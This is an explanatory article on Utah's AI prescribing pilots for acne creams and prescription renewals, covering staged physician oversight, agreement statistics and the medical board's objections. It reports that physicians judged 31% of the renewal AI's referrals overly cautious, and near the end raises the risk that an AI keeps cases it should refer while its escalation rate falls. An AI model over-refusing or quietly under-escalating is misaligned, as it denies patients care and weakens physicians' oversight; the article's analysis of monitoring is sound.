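The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin, as examples of the permitted drugs. The AI may not order oral hormones or other oral drugs that act on the whole body, which rules out isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The software blocks patients or refers them to a physician if they are pregnant or breastfeeding, have organ impairment or another reason to avoid the drugs, or score above 3.5 on a standard severity scale on which 4 usually means severe. Patients whose treatment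 isn't working also go to a clinician, and anyone can ask for a physician at any time at no extra cost.

Oversight loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out from Nolla's announcement:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
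| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | The rest | A 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, which has looser oversight, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, Nolla must notify the state within 24 hours and return to physician review of every prescription.

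### The earlier pilot and its first results

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has written and can't change a dose or start a drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, counts 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) notes that these drugs include corticosteroids and drugs that prevent blood clots. A mistake with one of those could do far more damage than a mistake with an acne cream, but a clinician has already judged that the patient should take the drug.

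The state published results from the first five months in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would still lack either physician's approval after the second review.

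The 97% figure is generous because a second opinion could change an objection to an approval, but not the reverse. If two physicians each objected to 9% of renewals independently, at least one would approve in 99% of cases, and both would approve in 83%. Real reviewers probably object to many of the same cases, which would narrow the gap. Nolla's 95% target is ambiguous in the same way, since two physicians review each of its first 100 patients and the target could mean approval by either or by both.

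A disagreement is not always a mistake by the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. When the AI declined to renew a prescription and referred the case for clinical reasons, physicians called 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent evaluation. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a drug, the AI and the reviewer could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records, and the slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the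 pilot.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses. A physician was still approving every renewal at seven months, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the combined work of the AI and the physicians.

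### What a run of cases without error can prove

Suppose a serious error occurs in a share p of cases, independently from one to the next. The chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

After a clean run of n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value at which the chance of a clean run is 5%. This limit is 3.0% for 100 cases and very close to 3/n for larger n.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of seeing a harm that strikes 1 patient in 5,000 |
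|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 95% |

Stage 1 can therefore reveal a system that is often wrong, but it provides almost no evidence about rare harms. Because two physicians approve each prescription first, the absence of injuries reflects their judgement as well as the AI's. The agreement rate is more informative, but 100 cases give only a rough estimate of it. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would still reach 95 out of 100 about 18% of the time. Reviewers may also read less closely as they get through more cases, as the testers of coding agents did, though 100 cases leave less time for that.

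Stage 2 supplies the first evidence about the AI acting alone. If its 500 patients include the 100 from stage 1, only 400 received a prescription that no physician had seen. Even if no problems appeared among those 400, a problem rate of about 0.7% would still be plausible. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the 500 are additional, which would lower that figure to 0.6%. The evidence is weaker still because patients who start a cream in the last week have only a few days to develop a side effect before the stage ends.

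In stage 3, the review of every reported side effect should pick up harms that patients notice. Harms they don't notice, such as those from treating rosacea, a different skin condition, as acne, have to be found through the monthly sample. Suppose the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes two such mistakes. A 10% sample would contain at least one of them in only about 19% of months, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. A sample that size is better for detecting a large rise in errors than for finding rare ones.

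Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL. If the system made no errors in that many cases, an error rate above 0.03% would be implausible, but the number of cases was published without the results. Even a good result would apply only to patients and photographs like those in the test, just as sepsis models' good results did not carry over to a new hospital.

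### Why the list carries much of the safety case

Even after 500 cases without a serious error, an error rate of up to 0.6% remains plausible. At that highest rate, Nolla would make a seriously wrong decision for 60 of every 10,000 people it treated. The harm to them would depend heavily on which drugs were on the list. A wrongly chosen cream may irritate the skin or cause an allergic reaction, and the patient can usually stop using it. If the list included isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, one of the 60 might be pregnant. The trial cannot show that errors are rare enough to make such a drug safe to include, so the state has kept it off the list.

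The list is also easy to enforce. Software can check each drug the model recommends against it and reject any that isn't there, just as the cooling system could reject a water temperature outside its range. Confirming that this check works doesn't require a series of patients.

The rules about who may use the service are less reliable. The pregnancy rule works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and says so. The severity limit appears to depend on the AI's reading of the photographs. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, for example, so the AI could rate severe acne as moderate, admit the patient and recommend too weak a treatment. Restricting the AI to a list of creams also doesn't protect a patient whose spot is really a skin cancer, because the harm comes from the missed diagnosis.

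The low stakes may explain why Nolla's tests are lighter than those for Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must approve that AI's first 250 cases, with more than 98% agreement, and then review the next 1,000 with a threshold of 99%. The state considers starting a treatment riskier than renewing one, so lighter tests for Nolla make sense only because a wrong acne cream usually does little harm.

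### When the count should start again

Doctronic's original agreement let it leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs. Common drugs would account for most of these prescriptions, and some drugs might have none. A clean record with statins, which lower cholesterol, is weak evidence that the AI can handle drugs that prevent clots.

The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications moves forward separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If there were ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have let them move forward after 25 prescriptions each. Even with no errors in those 25, a group's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. With no errors in 250, that upper limit falls to 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide,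 which treats irregular heartbeats.

The same reasoning applies to Nolla's patients. Fadul hopes to extend the service to people aged 13 and over, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Suppose the AI makes no serious errors with adults but makes them with 2% of teenagers. If 50 of the next 500 patients are teenagers, there is a 36% chance that it makes no serious errors with any of them. Together with the first 500, that would make 1,000 patients without a serious error, which seems to limit the error rate to 0.3%. But the results from the 50 teenagers alone would limit the error rate for teenagers only to about 6%.

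Changing the software can also make earlier evidence less relevant. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning that it was often too cautious. The extra approvals would come from doubtful cases that the AI used to pass to a physician, so its record on easier cases would be a poor guide to how well it handles them. Restarting the count for every small update would make improvement very slow. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update, and to restore physician review for any kind of patient or drug that the AI now handles differently.

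Nolla's agreement allows changes to the proposal if all parties approve them in writing. That clause does not itself require a new round of reviewed cases, but the state could add one each time the list grows, as it effectively did for Doctronic.

### Cheaper care and the physicians' objections

Supporters mainly argue that the programme would improve access to care. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, pointed to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Margaret Busse, head of the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that the programme should show where AI can be used responsibly in "low-risk interactions". Fadul adds that dermatologists would have more time for melanoma if they didn't have to treat basic acne cases.

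A cheap service helps people most when they would otherwise go without treatment. The gap in acne treatment is smaller than it sounds, because American pharmacies already sell adapalene, a close relative of tretinoin, without a prescription. Its over-the-counter sale supports the claim that such creams are low-risk, but also means the pilot adds less. Fadul's argument about melanoma has a similar weakness, since a dermatologist who examines a face for acne may notice a suspicious mole.

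The access argument is stronger for renewals because a missed refill can leave high blood pressure untreated. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medication, and says about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting it. These are the company's figures, and they don't show how many people an AI would help. The state said in its early update on Doctronic that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

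The strongest opposition has come from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). Its letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, concerned Doctronic and predates Nolla's pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and demanded that the state suspend the pilot immediately. According to Medical Economics (2026), the board warned that automated refills bypass critical clinical safeguards. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and kept the pilot running.

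The state's best answer to the board's objection at the time was that a physician still checked every refill. That will no longer be true once the first phase ends, so the objection will be stronger then. The state has largely conceded the board's point about consultation. It set up a working group with the board, and KSL reports that board members took part in developing Nolla's pilot.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that with the renewal pilot the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't reject AI prescribing but wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The state replies that an agreement covers one product and one set of tasks, and that every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name. The argument about limited scope is persuasive for Nolla, which is restricted to a handful of creams,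 while few doctors hold a licence that narrow. The argument about physicians is weaker, since from stage 2 onwards the named physician may not have seen the prescription before the patient received it.

Patients keep their right to sue, and the companies must carry insurance or cover claims themselves. These rules help compensate injured patients and give Nolla a reason to prevent injuries. Nolla also has a reason to refer fewer patients, because consultations are free to patients and presumably use physician time that Nolla pays for. The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating fewer cases. The monthly reports include escalation rates, but a falling rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that it is keeping cases it should refer. To tell which, physicians would need to review a sample of the cases that came close to a referral, as well as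 the random 10%.
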